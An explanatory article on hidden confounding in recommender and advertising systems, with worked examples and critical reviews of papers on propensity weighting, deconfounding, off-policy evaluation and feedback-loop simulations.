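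Hidden confounding can arise in such a system when engineers build the next model without some of the data that determined earlier choices. The company could look up all of these data, because a recommender chooses by calculation from stored data, whereas a doctor may choose a treatment for reasons that never reach the patient's file. But a recorded cause that is left out of the model biases it just as an unrecorded cause would.

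### Five days at an advertising company

In the paper's story, a team chooses ads using one or both of two visitor features, x₁ and x₂. Each night the team trains a new click model on that day's log alone. During the day, the system follows an epsilon-greedy policy, which usually shows the ad with the highest predicted click rate but sometimes picks one at random, so the log includes some data on every ad.

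The paper gives no click rates, so this example is invented. A camping shop has three ads, for a tent, a lamp and a pair of boots. The feature x₁ is the kind of website the visitor is reading, and x₂ is whether they have bought from the shop before. All the figures are for one kind of website, with 10,000 new and 10,000 returning customers a day. The policy shows its top-ranked ad 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time.

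| Day | How the system chooses ads | Click rate | Features in the model trained that night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At random | 6.5% | x₁ |
| 1 | By x₁ (mostly tents) | 6.85% | x₁ and x₂ |
| 2 | By x₁ and x₂ (mostly tents for new customers, boots for returning ones) | 7.2% | x₁ |
| 3 | By x₁ (mostly boots) | 6.5% | x₁ |
| 4 | By x₁ (mostly tents) | 6.85% | x₁ |

Clicks rise when the team adds the second feature, but the team decides that the gain isn't worth the engineering effort. It goes back to the Day 0 procedure and trains a model with x₁ alone on the latest log. This time the model picks the wrong ad, and the click rate on Day 3 is no better than with random choice. The cause is visible in the Day 2 log.

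| Ad | New customers | Returning customers | Whole log | Click rate if everyone saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 240 of 8,000 (3%) | 110 of 1,000 (11%) | 350 of 9,000 (3.9%) | 7% |
| Lamp | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 120 of 2,000 (6%) | 6% |
| Boots | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 960 of 8,000 (12%) | 970 of 9,000 (10.8%) | 6.5% |

Returning customers click more on everything, and they saw most of the boots ads. The boots therefore rank higher because of who saw their ads, while the tent, which would do best if everyone saw it, comes last. As in the ice-cream shop example, testing on held-out records from the same log would not reveal the error.

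The system recovers on Day 4. It chose poorly on Day 3, but it ignored whether customers were new, so each ad was shown to the same mix of customers and the ads could be compared fairly from the log.

Merkov and colleagues simulated this scenario with two features of five values each, ten possible actions and 400,000 samples. The click rate fell on Day 3 and recovered on Days 4 and 5. They plot the rates without giving numbers, and the size of the fall would depend on the click rates they chose for the simulation.

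### Ignorability and the missing arrow

With x₁ held fixed, the graphs for the two days differ by one arrow:

```
        Day 1                              Day 2

    Customer type (x₂)               Customer type (x₂)
              \                        /           \
               v                      v             v
  Ad (a) ---> Click (c)            Ad (a) ------> Click (c)
```

On Day 1, the customer type affected clicks but not the choice of ad. Statisticians call such a variable ignorable, meaning a model can leave it out and still estimate the ad's effect correctly. On Day 2, the system used the customer type to choose ads, which opened a backdoor path from the ad through the customer type to the click. The team's training code was the same as on Day 0, but the policy that produced the training data had changed.

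The backdoor formula gives the right answer on both days:

P(c|do(a), x₁) = Σ P(c|a, x₁, x₂) · P(x₂|x₁), summed over the values of x₂.

On Day 1, the model with x₁ alone already estimates this quantity, because returning customers make up half of every ad's audience. On Day 2, they make up 11% of the tent's audience and 89% of the boots'. The formula replaces those unequal shares with one half for every ad, as it did for the two seasons, so the tent's adjusted rate is 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 11% = 7%.

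### Simpson's paradox in a log of ad clicks

The tent has a higher click rate than the lamp among new customers and among returning customers, but a lower one in the whole log. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, is an extreme form of confounding, and a policy can choose the wrong ad even when no reversal occurs. The boots, for example, do beat the tent among returning customers, and the log only exaggerates how well they would do with all customers.

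Bottou, Peters and colleagues found a similar reversal on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012). They looked at pages with at least two ads in the main column and asked whether a strong first ad raises or lowers clicks on the second. The table gives clicks on the second ad, with percentages calculated from the counts. "Weak" and "strong" refer to the click rates predicted by Bing's model.

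| | All pages | Weak second ad | Strong second ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak first ad | 124 of 2,000 (6.2%) | 92 of 1,823 (5.0%) | 32 of 176 (18.2%) |
| Strong first ad | 149 of 2,000 (7.5%) | 71 of 1,500 (4.7%) | 78 of 500 (15.6%) |

Overall, people clicked more on the second ad when the first was strong, but within each group of second ads, they clicked less. The likely common cause is what the user wanted, since someone searching for a product to buy is more likely to click on any ad. But the sample is small, and the difference within each of the two groups is smaller than its standard error, so the reversal could be due to chance.

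Bottou and colleagues use the example to warn that Bing could lose money by using a more accurate model. If engineers gave the model the first ad's predicted click rate as a new input, its predictions for the second ad would probably become more accurate. On commercial searches, these predictions would also be lower, so Bing would move some of those ads to the sidebar, where fewer people click.

### How an A/B test can prolong the bias

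The camping shop's team recovered after one day because it stopped using x₂. If it instead compares the two models in an A/B test, x₂ stays in use. Suppose group A gets ads chosen by x₁ alone, group B gets ads chosen by both features, and the team trains both models on one combined log. Group B's model is sound because it includes x₂. But group A's model lacks x₂, and half of its training data comes from a policy that used x₂.

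With equal groups, the model for group A estimates a click rate of 10.0% for boots and 5.9% for the tent after the first day, so it switches to boots. After the next day, the gap is only slightly narrower, with estimates of 8.0% for boots and 4.5% for the tent, and the model keeps choosing boots until the test ends. Merkov and colleagues found the same persistence in their simulation, where group A's click rate stayed low when the models trained on a combined log but not when each model trained on its own group's log.

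The shared log also distorts the test's result. In the camping shop, group B's click rate is 7.2% and group A's is 6.5%, so the second feature appears to add 0.7 percentage points. A properly trained model for group A would reach 6.85%, so the true benefit is 0.35 points, half as large. Randomly assigning users does not prevent this, because the distortion arises when the models train on each other's data.

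### Separate models for clicks and sales

Advertisers usually care about sales more than clicks, and a system often estimates the two separately:

P(click and sale|a, x) = P(sale|a, x, click) · P(click|a, x).

The formula is correct if both models use the same features x, but different teams may build the models and choose different features. If only the sales model uses the customer type, the customer type still affects which ad people see through the combined score, so the click model has the same problem as the model trained on Day 2. A feature used only by the click model can bias the sales model in the same way.

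The sales model learns only from people who clicked, who account for 1,440 of the 20,000 records on Day 2. A complicated model might overfit such a small sample, which is a good reason to use fewer features, but leaving features out also makes confounding more likely.

Choosing ads at random would not fully fix a mismatch between the models, because most people who click on the boots would still be returning customers. If the sales model doesn't include customer type, a new customer's score is their chance of clicking multiplied by a purchase rate that comes mainly from returning customers.

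The same thing can happen when one model decides whether to show an ad and another decides which ad to show. Merkov and colleagues recommend training a single click model on all the features that affected either decision. If the live system needs two simpler policies, engineers can search for the pair that does best according to the full model.

### Remedies and their costs

Adding a feature to every model at once is safe. Removing one is risky, and so is adding it to only some of the models. The paper suggests several ways to limit the damage:

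- **Give each version in an A/B test its own log.** This removes the bias, but each model has less data to learn from.
- **Wait until the affected data leave the training window.** The company has to use the biased model in the meantime. With a 30-day window, the camping shop would favour the boots for 29 days.
- **Apply the backdoor formula.** The live system can then use x₁ alone, but the team still has to train a model with both features and estimate how common each customer type is. This gives up much of the saving that led it to drop x₂.
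- **Use a balancing score.** This is a short summary of how the omitted features affected the choice of ad. If the policy uses those features only through the score, every model can include the score in their place. It saves little when the omitted feature has two values, but could replace hundreds of features.

A team that marks which ads the system picked at random could also train on those records alone. They are free of this bias, but they make up only 30% of the camping shop's log.

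The argument about the missing arrow is sound, but the word "pervasive" in the paper's title is harder to support. Merkov and colleagues acknowledge they are speculating about other companies. They reason that many systems combine separate models, that avoiding confounding takes discipline, and that nobody has published how to do it. They report no measurements from Criteo's own system.

### Judging a new policy from an old log

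Companies also use logs to decide which policy to try next. Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. A common method weights each logged response by the probability that the new policy would make the same choice, divided by the probability that the old policy would. This works if the old policy's probabilities are known for each user. Researchers using public data rarely know them, so they often estimate them by counting how often each item appears.

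Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, show how this can lead to choosing the wrong policy. In their example, one item satisfies 70% of all users, while the other satisfies everyone in a minority group and no one else. The old policy had access to each user's group and usually showed the better item, but the log omits the group.

Suppose the minority is 40% of users and the old policy chose the worse item 10% of the time. The niche item then satisfied 86% of the users who saw it, so it looks better than the popular one, but it would satisfy only 40% if everyone saw it. With a minority of this size, the method selects the right item only if the old policy chose the worse one more than 22% of the time. Jeunen and London found the same kind of error in simulations with two million samples. The error disappeared as the old policy approached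 random choice.

Weights based on counts of how often the system showed each item do not correct for the confounding. For a policy that always shows one item, the weighted estimate equals that item's raw success rate in the log.

The usual diagnostics can't detect the problem either. One compares each item's estimated chance of being shown with how often it appears, but the researchers calculated those chances from the same frequencies, so the two always match. Another checks that the weights average 1. If an item appears in a quarter of the records, its weight is 4 in those and 0 in the rest, so the average is 1 whether or not the old policy was confounded.

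*The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) had already identified the deployed recommender as a confounder and proposed a weighted evaluation to correct for it. Jeunen and London point out that the weights assume the deployed recommender treated all users alike. A personalised recommender violates that assumption, so the correction can leave the confounding in place.

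### Feedback loops in simulation

A company that repeatedly trains on its own recommendations creates a feedback loop. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated such loops with 100 users, ten new items at each step and six recommenders. Two were for comparison, one that recommended items at random and an "ideal" one that used each user's true preferences. The other four were based on popularity, item attributes, social connections and matrix factorisation.

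Each user chose one item per step, based on a slightly inaccurate estimate of how much they would like it and on its position in the list. The tenth item had to be more than six times as appealing as the first to be chosen over it. Users' preferences never changed, so any change in their behaviour came from the recommendations.

The researchers paired each user with the most similar other user, according to the recommender, and measured how much their chosen items overlapped. When the recommenders trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above its level under ideal recommendations and then returned to it. When they trained at every step, all except the random one raised the overlap further, without a matching gain in how much users liked their choices. Users who lost the most satisfaction tended to be those whose choices had become most like their partner's.

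Chaney and colleagues also argue that testing new recommenders on a log favours those that resemble the recommender that produced it. MovieLens, for example, recommends films by collaborative filtering, so collaborative filtering probably does better on MovieLens data than it would elsewhere. They advise companies at least to record which recommender was running when each response occurred.

A research group at Princeton later rebuilt the simulation from the published description. In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) ran 400 trials for each recommender and got similar but not identical results, with much more overlap under repeated training. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) report in a companion paper, *Simulation as Experiment*, that they had first paired users by their true preferences. That one-line change to the code reversed part of the conclusion, because matrix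 factorisation and the attribute-based recommender then produced *less* overlap than ideal recommendations.

The original pairing probably makes excess overlap more likely, because a recommender tends to give similar lists to users it considers similar, even if their real tastes differ. But Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, and every recommender except the random one still produced more overlap than the ideal one. Their claim about the whole population is therefore better supported than their claim about similar users.

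Winecoff and colleagues compare simulations of this kind to laboratory experiments. A simulation can isolate one cause and show that it is enough to produce an effect under stated rules. It also provides information missing from logs, such as users' true preferences. *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (2021) adds that developers can run many simulations at once without exposing real users to a bad system, whereas live experiments are costly and a company can run only a few at a time.

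But a simulation can't show how common or how large the effect is in real systems. The fall on Day 3 proves that dropping a feature can reduce clicks, which also follows from the algebra, but it doesn't show how often companies drop features or how much they lose when they do. Chaney's users never tire of similar items and never develop new tastes, either of which could change how much similar choices harm them. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020), which itself relies heavily on simulation, warns that success in a simulation doesn't justify claims about real use.

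### Separating song features from user signals at Spotify

*Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from Spotify and the University of Warwick that has been tested both live and in simulations. It addresses links that a deployed policy creates between users and irrelevant item features. Suppose an old system showed songs with a certain tag mainly to heavy listeners, who finish most songs. The tag then predicts that people will finish a song, although it doesn't affect anyone's enjoyment. A new model that relies on the tag can score those songs wrongly for other listeners.

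The method divides the item T into causal features T_C and non-causal features T_nC. Z is the recorded information about the user and context, and Y is the response. It makes two assumptions:

- Once T_C and Z are known, T_nC does not help predict Y.
- T_nC contains information about Z that T_C does not.

Nobody has to say which features are causal. The network learns a representation g(T) of the item that maximises

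I(g(T); Y|Z) − λ · I(g(T); Z).

I stands for mutual information, which is zero when two variables are independent and grows as one better predicts the other. The first term rewards information about the item that helps predict the response for a given user. The second penalises information about the user contained in the item's representation, though the model can still use Z directly. Removing the tag from g(T) leaves the first term unchanged under the first assumption and reduces the penalty under the second, so the total improves.

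Useful features can also be linked to users, since a good recommender shows jazz to people who like jazz. If λ is too large, the penalty removes that information too. Felekis and colleagues prove that all of T_C survives if λ stays below a threshold, but that threshold can't be observed. They suggest raising λ until accuracy on ordinary validation data falls by more than the company will accept.

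A second network, called a critic, learns to distinguish real pairs of item representations and users from shuffled ones. The main model receives the critic's training signal with its sign reversed, which pushes it towards item representations that don't help the critic tell the two apart. The researchers used bounds on the mutual information to estimate that it fell at least fivefold in Spotify's model. The upper bound is guaranteed only for a perfect critic, so a weak critic could make the reduction look larger than it was.

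The paper overstates the problem in saying that a standard model of Y given T and Z will learn the spurious link. Under the first assumption, a perfectly fitted model that includes Z would not depend on T_nC. The camping shop's model with both features was sound for the same reason. The link can do harm only if the model captures the effect of Z imperfectly, either because the data are limited or because that effect is hard to learn. The method is therefore better understood as a way to keep the model from using T_nC as an easy shortcut than as a correction for a missing confounder.

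The test on KuaiRand contains such a shortcut. The researchers took real user and video features, generated artificial clicks from them, and gave each record an irrelevant code with 16 possible values. In training, the code was closely tied to a complicated function of the user's features, and this function strongly affected clicks. Using the code was easier than learning the function. For the shifted test, the researchers assigned the code at random and changed nothing else. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

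| | AUC, usual codes | AUC, random codes | Recall@5, random codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.7249 | 0.6914 | 0.570 |
| Spotify's method | 0.7218 | 0.7212 | 0.585 |
| Training with randomised codes | 0.7243 | 0.7243 | 0.588 |

The method removed nearly all of the drop without anyone specifying which feature was irrelevant. It also slightly reduced accuracy on the usual data, by more than chance would explain given the error ranges. Randomising the code during training worked slightly better, but it requires knowing where the shortcut is.

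Spotify then tested the method on a ranker for personalised playlists, with millions of users. The new model had the same capacity as the existing one and performed about equally well offline. Over two weeks, it raised songs streamed by 0.75% (95% confidence interval 0.54–0.96%) and minutes played by 0.50% (0.27–0.73%), while skips fell by 0.61% (0.47–0.74%).

The gain appeared online but not offline, as the theory predicts, and the error ranges make chance an unlikely explanation. But the test doesn't show which song features the model stopped using, or whether another way of restraining it would have worked as well. The penalty also covers only the user and context information that Spotify recorded. Felekis and colleagues say this information "almost surely" omits some relevant confounders, and their method can't remove a correlation that comes only from those.

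## Film ratings: causes that nobody measured

Recommender systems don't record many of the reasons people choose a song or a film. A film site records that a user gave a western five stars, but not that a friend had recommended it. People also tend to watch and rate films they expect to like, so their ratings are higher than those they would give to films picked at random. A model trained on these ratings can overestimate how much people would like films they would never have chosen.

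In *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues compare a set of film ratings to a medical study in which patients choose their own drugs. Watching a film is the treatment and the rating is the outcome. The question is what rating a user would give a film if somebody made them watch it.

### Counting rare ratings more heavily

Their correction uses the propensity, here the probability P that a given user rates a given film. Inverse propensity weighting divides each recorded error by its propensity:

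estimated error = (1 / number of user–film pairs) × Σ error / P, summed over the recorded ratings.

Suppose one user loves horror and hates romance, another has the opposite taste, and a model predicts five stars for every film.

| User and film | True rating | Error of the prediction | Chance of a rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror fan, horror film | 5 | 0 | 80% | 1.25 |
| Horror fan, romance | 1 | 4 | 20% | 5 |
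| Romance fan, horror film | 1 | 4 | 20% | 5 |
| Romance fan, romance | 5 | 0 | 80% | 1.25 |

The model's true average error is 2. On a site with many such users, 80% of the recorded ratings would be fives, so the average recorded error would be only 0.8. With weighting, each recorded one-star rating also represents four that nobody entered, and the expected estimate of the average error is 2.

The estimate is correct on average but can be far off in a single log. With just these four pairs, it is 0 if neither one-star rating appears (a 64% chance), 5 if one does (32%) and 10 if both do (4%). Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of pairs often reduces this variation but adds a small bias.

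Schnabel and colleagues tested the weighting on MovieLens ratings, using a model to fill in the missing ones so that they knew every "true" rating. They then compared two sets of predictions. The first gave five stars to many one-star films, and the second gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The first set had the larger true error, 0.102 against 0.026. Unweighted averages put the errors at 0.011 and 0.173, reversing the order, while the weighted estimates matched the true values.

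The same weights can go into training. On Yahoo! R3, a set of song ratings, weighting reduced the mean squared error on randomly chosen songs from 1.891 to 0.989. On Coat, a simulated coat shop, it fell from 1.202 to 1.093. The researchers estimated the propensities for Coat from recorded facts about the shoppers and coats, but for Yahoo they set aside 5% of the random ratings to learn how often people give each number of stars. Part of the much larger gain on Yahoo may come from that extra information.

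### A friend's tip

Weighting requires correct propensities, and an unmeasured cause can make the estimates wrong. Schnabel and colleagues mention a friend's recommendation as one such cause. Suppose 200 users look identical in the log, but friends have recommended a film to 100 of them because it suits their taste. These 100 would all rate the film 5, and 80 of them watch it. The other 100 would all rate it 2, and 20 of them watch it. If all 200 watched and rated the film, the average rating would be 3.5, but the recorded average is (80 × 5 + 20 × 2)/100 = 4.4.

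Half of these users watched the film, so the site estimates a propensity of 50% for each of them. Every rating then gets a weight of 2, which leaves the average at 4.4. The true propensities would give weights of 1.25 and 5, and an average of 3.5. More users would not help, because the log would still not record who had received a tip. In the advertising system, by contrast, engineers could look up the customer type they had dropped.

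If the site asked a small random sample of the 200 users to watch the film, it would find that half rate it 5 and half rate it 2. Comparing this with the log would show that people who would rate the film 5 are four times as likely to watch it. Schnabel and colleagues used the random Yahoo ratings in this way, assuming that the chance of a recorded rating depends only on the number of stars.

### A substitute for the missing cause

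In *The Deconfounded Recommender*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2018) try to correct for hidden causes without random ratings. They reason that a cause that affects many choices leaves a pattern in them. Suppose half of all users are fans of westerns. Fans have an 80% chance of watching any given western, and other users have a 20% chance, so half of all users watch each one. If the choices were unrelated, 25% of users would watch both of two westerns, but 34% do. The excess reveals a common cause even if nobody recorded who is a fan.

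The method has two stages. The first fits a factor model to the record of who watched what, ignoring the ratings. Each user u gets a short list of non-negative numbers π_u, and each film i gets a similar list λ_i. The model treats each entry in the viewing record as a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean π_u · λ_i. The fitted model gives an expected exposure â_ui for each user and film, and this value serves as the substitute confounder.

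The second stage adds the substitute to an ordinary rating model:

rating = θ_u · β_i + γ_u × â_ui + noise.

The first term combines the user's preferences with the film's attributes, and γ_u measures how the user's ratings vary with expected exposure. In the paper's example, a user mostly watches westerns but has also enjoyed two Korean dramas, which are hard to find where she lives. An ordinary model gives those two ratings little influence. The deconfounded model takes into account that she was unlikely to come across Korean dramas, and recommends more of them.

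The way the model is fitted may weaken the correction. Films the user did not rate enter the training data as zeros, and for these the model uses only the term γ_u × â_ui. The model fits these zeros best when γ_u is zero, and on Yahoo! R3 they outnumber the ratings by almost fifty to one.

The supporting theorem assumes that no confounder affects exposure to only one film and that the number of films grows without limit. The first assumption fails if, for example, an actor's cousin watches one film and rates it highly out of loyalty. Because that loyalty affects only one choice, it leaves no pattern across choices.

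### Songs, coats and films

Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of rating model on Yahoo! R3 and Coat, training on ratings that users chose to give and testing on ratings of randomly selected items. Each cell lists the scores for the ordinary, propensity-weighted and deconfounded models, in that order. Higher NDCG and lower squared error are better.

| Rating model | Yahoo, NDCG | Yahoo, error | Coat, NDCG | Coat, error |
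|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic factorisation | 0.772 / 0.791 / 0.819 | 1.963 / 1.893 / 1.768 | 0.728 / 0.732 / 0.743 | 1.422 / 1.358 / 1.341 |
| Poisson factorisation | 0.789 / 0.792 / 0.802 | 1.539 / 1.513 / 1.447 | 0.713 / 0.693 / 0.743 | 1.657 / 1.631 / 1.657 |
| Weighted factorisation | 0.820 / 0.804 / 0.823 | 2.047 / 1.845 / 1.658 | 0.738 / 0.681 / 0.744 | 1.658 / 1.612 / 1.569 |

The deconfounded model ranked items best in all six comparisons, though some of the margins are tiny and the results have no error ranges. Contrary to the paper's claim, it did not predict ratings more accurately in every comparison. With Poisson factorisation on Coat, its error was equal to the ordinary model's and higher than the weighted model's. For new users on Coat, deconfounding raised the error of probabilistic factorisation from 1.490 to 1.540.

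The propensity-weighted models also did much worse here than in the original paper. Schnabel and colleagues reported errors of 0.989 on Yahoo and 1.093 on Coat, both well below the best deconfounded scores of 1.447 and 1.341. Wang and colleagues chose their settings by ranking quality, which may have made the star predictions less accurate. Their comparison therefore shows that deconfounding improved their own models, but it is weak evidence that the method is better than propensity weighting.

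On two MovieLens datasets, which have no random ratings, the deconfounded model beat the weighted one in five of six comparisons of squared error. The error was averaged film by film, so that obscure films counted as much as famous ones. But every test rating came from somebody who had chosen to rate the film, so this test can't show whether the method corrects for self-selection.

Their simulations, with 5,000 users and 5,000 items, did include every user's true ratings. All the models became less accurate as the hidden cause grew stronger, and the deconfounded models lost the least accuracy. However, the simulated choices came from nearly the same Poisson model that the method fits, so the test was about as favourable to the method as possible.

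### Do many choices reveal the effect?

The deconfounded recommender applies the deconfounder, a general method that Wang and Blei proposed in 2018. D'Amour (2019) argues in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* that observing many choices does not by itself identify their effects. Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen raised the same objection.

One of D'Amour's counterexamples has a hidden cause with two values. In a film version, the hidden cause could be whether a user is a western fan. Suppose a factor model correctly finds that 20% of all users are western fans, but that half of the users with a particular viewing history are. Half of the users with that history like a certain new film. The log doesn't determine what share of *all* users would like the film if they had the same history, because it fits each row of this table equally well.

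| Fans with this history who like the film | Others with this history who like it | Share of all users who would like it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 100% | 80% |

The log gives the totals but not which of these people are fans. A longer history can separate fans from others, but if only fans ever have a certain history, nobody can observe how other people with that history would respond. The choices can't both fully reveal the hidden cause and vary independently of it.

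His other counterexample is linear. If U is the hidden cause, A the list of choices and Y the rating, then A = αU + noise and Y = β · A + γU + noise. The covariance between choices and rating is

Cov(A, Y) = Cov(A)β + γVar(U)α.

The data determine the left side and Cov(A), but not how much of the association comes from the hidden cause. A larger second term with a smaller β fits equally well. In D'Amour's numerical example, the data are compatible with effects of the opposite sign to the true ones and with effects nearly twice as large. Adding more choices doesn't narrow this range if each choice's effect shrinks enough to keep the variance of the outcome stable.

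Wang and colleagues reply that these examples rest on different assumptions. Their recommender estimates how watching one film affects the rating of that film, not the effect of changing a user's whole history. They rely on a theorem of Wang and Blei, in which some choices reveal the hidden cause and the others are the treatments. A user's other films can show that she is a western fan without settling whether she will watch this particular western. Wang and Blei's follow-up paper, *Multiple Causes* (2019), develops the idea that some choices can act as proxies for the cause behind the others.

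The reply answers the counterexamples well, because a recommender usually does need to predict the response to one more film. But the theorem requires the other films to reveal the hidden cause exactly, and D'Amour (2019), in *Comment*, points out that all the confounding is then effectively observed. He suggests using the factor model to test whether any confounding remains, which could show that an effect can't be estimated. The split-door method used on the Amazon logs is one of his examples.

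Real histories are often too short to meet the requirement. Suppose fans watch 60% of westerns and other people watch 40%. If we know whether someone watched each of two westerns, the best guess about whether they are a fan is wrong 40% of the time. The error rate falls to 19% with 20 westerns and about 0.2% with 200. Yahoo! R3 has only about 20 ratings per user, spread across all kinds of songs.

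### Christmas films in July

Seasons satisfy the assumption that a confounder must affect more than one film. In December, people watch more Christmas films and probably enjoy them more too. But the deconfounded recommender gives each user a single list π_u for the whole log, so whether that list captures the season depends on when people used the site.

If some users were active only in December and others only in July, their histories would differ, and the factor model could detect this. But it would treat the difference as a lasting trait, so it would still represent a December user who came back in July as someone who watches Christmas films.

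If everybody used the site all year, the factor model would capture hardly any of the season's effect, because it learns from differences between users and all of them went through the same December. Suppose a user gives a Christmas film 5 stars in December but would give it 2 in July. Nearly all of her recorded ratings of such films come from December, so the model predicts almost 5 for that month. It predicts the same for July, because neither π_u nor the expected exposure changes with the date.

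Fixing this with a separate list for each user and month would leave very little data for inferring a hidden cause, because a user with 20 ratings a year would average fewer than two per list. A film site, like the shop with ice cream and T-shirts, could more simply record the date and use it as an input. Even that may not work on MovieLens, because people often rate films long after watching them.

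### Proxies for a hidden cause

D'Amour recommends proxy variables as one alternative. A proxy is a recorded variable that depends on the hidden cause, such as whether one of the user's friends has rated the film highly. In the tip example, suppose 90% of the users who got a tip have such a friend, and 10% of the others do.

Adjusting for the proxy as if it were the tip removes only about half of the bias. The average recorded rating is 4.92 among users with such a friend and 2.92 among the rest. Each group contains 100 users, so the adjusted average is 3.92, compared with 4.4 in the raw log and a true value of 3.5.

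If the site knew the 90% and 10% rates, it could correct its estimate. Of the 100 people who watched the film, 74 have such a friend and 26 do not. If T viewers got a tip and N did not, then 0.9T + 0.1N = 74 and 0.1T + 0.9N = 26, so T = 80 and N = 20. The same calculation on the sums of the ratings gives the averages of 5 and 2, and hence the correct 3.5.

In practice the site would have to estimate those rates, usually from further proxies. It would also have to assume that the friend's rating is related to the user's watching and rating only through the tip. That assumption fails if the site displays friends' ratings, because seeing one could persuade the user to watch. The iDCF method applies this kind of reasoning to recommenders.

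### How strong could the hidden cause be?

Another approach is to assume a limit on the hidden cause's strength. The Robust Deconfounder, which Ding and co-authors published in 2022, assumes that a hidden cause can multiply or divide the odds of exposure by at most a factor Γ. If the estimated propensity is p, the correct weight then lies between

1 + (1/p − 1)/Γ and 1 + (1/p − 1) × Γ.

In the tip example, p is 50% and the true propensities are 80% and 20%, so the true odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4 instead of even. A Γ of 4 is therefore large enough to include the true propensities. It allows weights from 1.25 to 5, which put the average rating between 3.5 and 4.8. This range shows that 4.4 may be far too high, but it depends on Γ, which the site can't estimate from its log.

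The Robust Deconfounder trains a model to have the smallest error under the worst weights in the range. *PUID* (Li, 2026), written as part of a graduation thesis, describes and extends this objective. In the simplest version, the total error is largest when every weight takes its upper limit, because errors are never negative. All 100 ratings of the recommended film would then get a weight of 5, and the predicted average would stay at 4.4.

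On sparse data, these upper limits also give pairs almost the same relative weights as ordinary weighting. With Γ = 4, a pair with a propensity of 2% gets a weight of 197 instead of 50, and a pair with a propensity of 4% gets 97 instead of 25, so both weights are almost four times as large. A "doubly robust" version also predicts the missing errors and uses the weighted ratings to correct those predictions. These corrections can be positive or negative, so the worst case depends on the model.

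### PUID's personal bounds

Li argues that one Γ for everybody is too crude, because a site knows much more about some users and items than about others. PUID gives each user–item pair its own bound, based on how much the recorded features reduce uncertainty about exposure:

Γ = α × (reduction from user features) + β × (further reduction from item features).

Li measures uncertainty by entropy, and justifies the method by saying that hidden causes have little left to explain when recorded features predict exposure well. But the formula gives a larger Γ in that case, which assumes a stronger hidden cause. It can also give a Γ below 1, which puts the lower limit above the upper one. In the Coat dataset, users rated 8% of the coats, so the entropy of exposure is 0.28 with natural logarithms. With α = 2 and β = 5, as in one of Li's tests, the features would have to explain over 70% of that entropy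 before Γ reached 1. The code may rescale these values, but Li doesn't mention it.

The evidence for the entropy rule is also weak. Li hid some MovieLens features and found that the recorded and hidden features both always reduced uncertainty. This has to be true, since extra information can't raise average entropy. Li also suggests that the two reductions are roughly proportional, but for user features their ratio ranged from 0.12 to 33.42.

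The table gives UAUC, the AUC calculated for each user and then averaged. KuaiRec contains viewing records from Kuaishou, and Li deleted some of them to simulate the biased training set.

| | Coat | Yahoo! R3 | KuaiRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.6606 | 0.5874 | 0.6781 |
| Propensity weighting | 0.6627 | 0.5930 | 0.7446 |
| Propensity weighting, one bound for all | 0.6671 | 0.6096 | 0.7574 |
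| Propensity weighting, PUID | 0.6763 | 0.6143 | 0.7656 |
| Doubly robust | 0.6797 | 0.6133 | 0.7468 |
| Doubly robust, one bound for all | 0.6827 | 0.6088 | 0.7635 |
| Doubly robust, PUID | 0.6843 | 0.6178 | 0.7677 |

PUID beat the single bound in all six comparisons, but by only 0.002 to 0.009. Li also removed 10% to 80% of the training ratings at random and described this as increasing hidden confounding, but random removal makes the data scarcer without strengthening any hidden cause. With half the ratings removed, the single bound beat PUID under propensity weighting on both Coat and Yahoo. These reversals are about as large as the original gains, so the gains could be noise.

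### What 290 shoppers can settle

Most of this evidence comes from two collections of ratings of randomly chosen items. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) describes both as widely used for testing corrections.

| | Ratings users chose to give | Random ratings | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 (in use by 2009) | 311,704 from 15,400 users | 54,000 from 5,400 users, 10 each | 1,000 songs |
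| Coat (2016) | 6,960 from 290 users, 24 each | 4,640 from the same users, 16 each | 300 coats |

Each Coat user rated only 16 random coats. If a user liked four of them, chance gives that user's AUC a standard error of about 0.17. Averaging over 290 users reduces it to about 0.01, which is larger than any of PUID's gains over the single bound. Two models tested on the same ratings share some of this error, so their difference is more precise than either score. Even so, a gain of 0.002 on Coat is very weak evidence of an improvement without a published error range.

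The collections also cover a narrow range of behaviour. The Coat shoppers were paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, whom the researchers asked to find the coat they would most like to buy. They didn't spend their own money or wear the coat. Catalogues of 300 coats or 1,000 songs are tiny compared with a modern platform's. Each collection also captures only one point in time, so researchers can use it to test whether a method corrects for self-selection then, but not whether the correction still works in another season.

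KuaiRec has many more records. *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (2024) reports 4,676,570 records from 1,411 users and 3,327 videos. These cover more than 99% of the possible user-video pairs, so self-selection is hardly a problem. But KuaiRec covers only one app and has fewer users than Yahoo's random test.

### A permanent stream of random videos

Kuaishou has since made random exposure a permanent part of its service. With a small fixed probability, it adds a randomly chosen video to a user's feed at a random position. A friend's tip can still affect how much the user likes such a video, but not whether the system shows it. In *ConAlign*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the records of these random exposures to correct a model trained mainly on the ordinary log.

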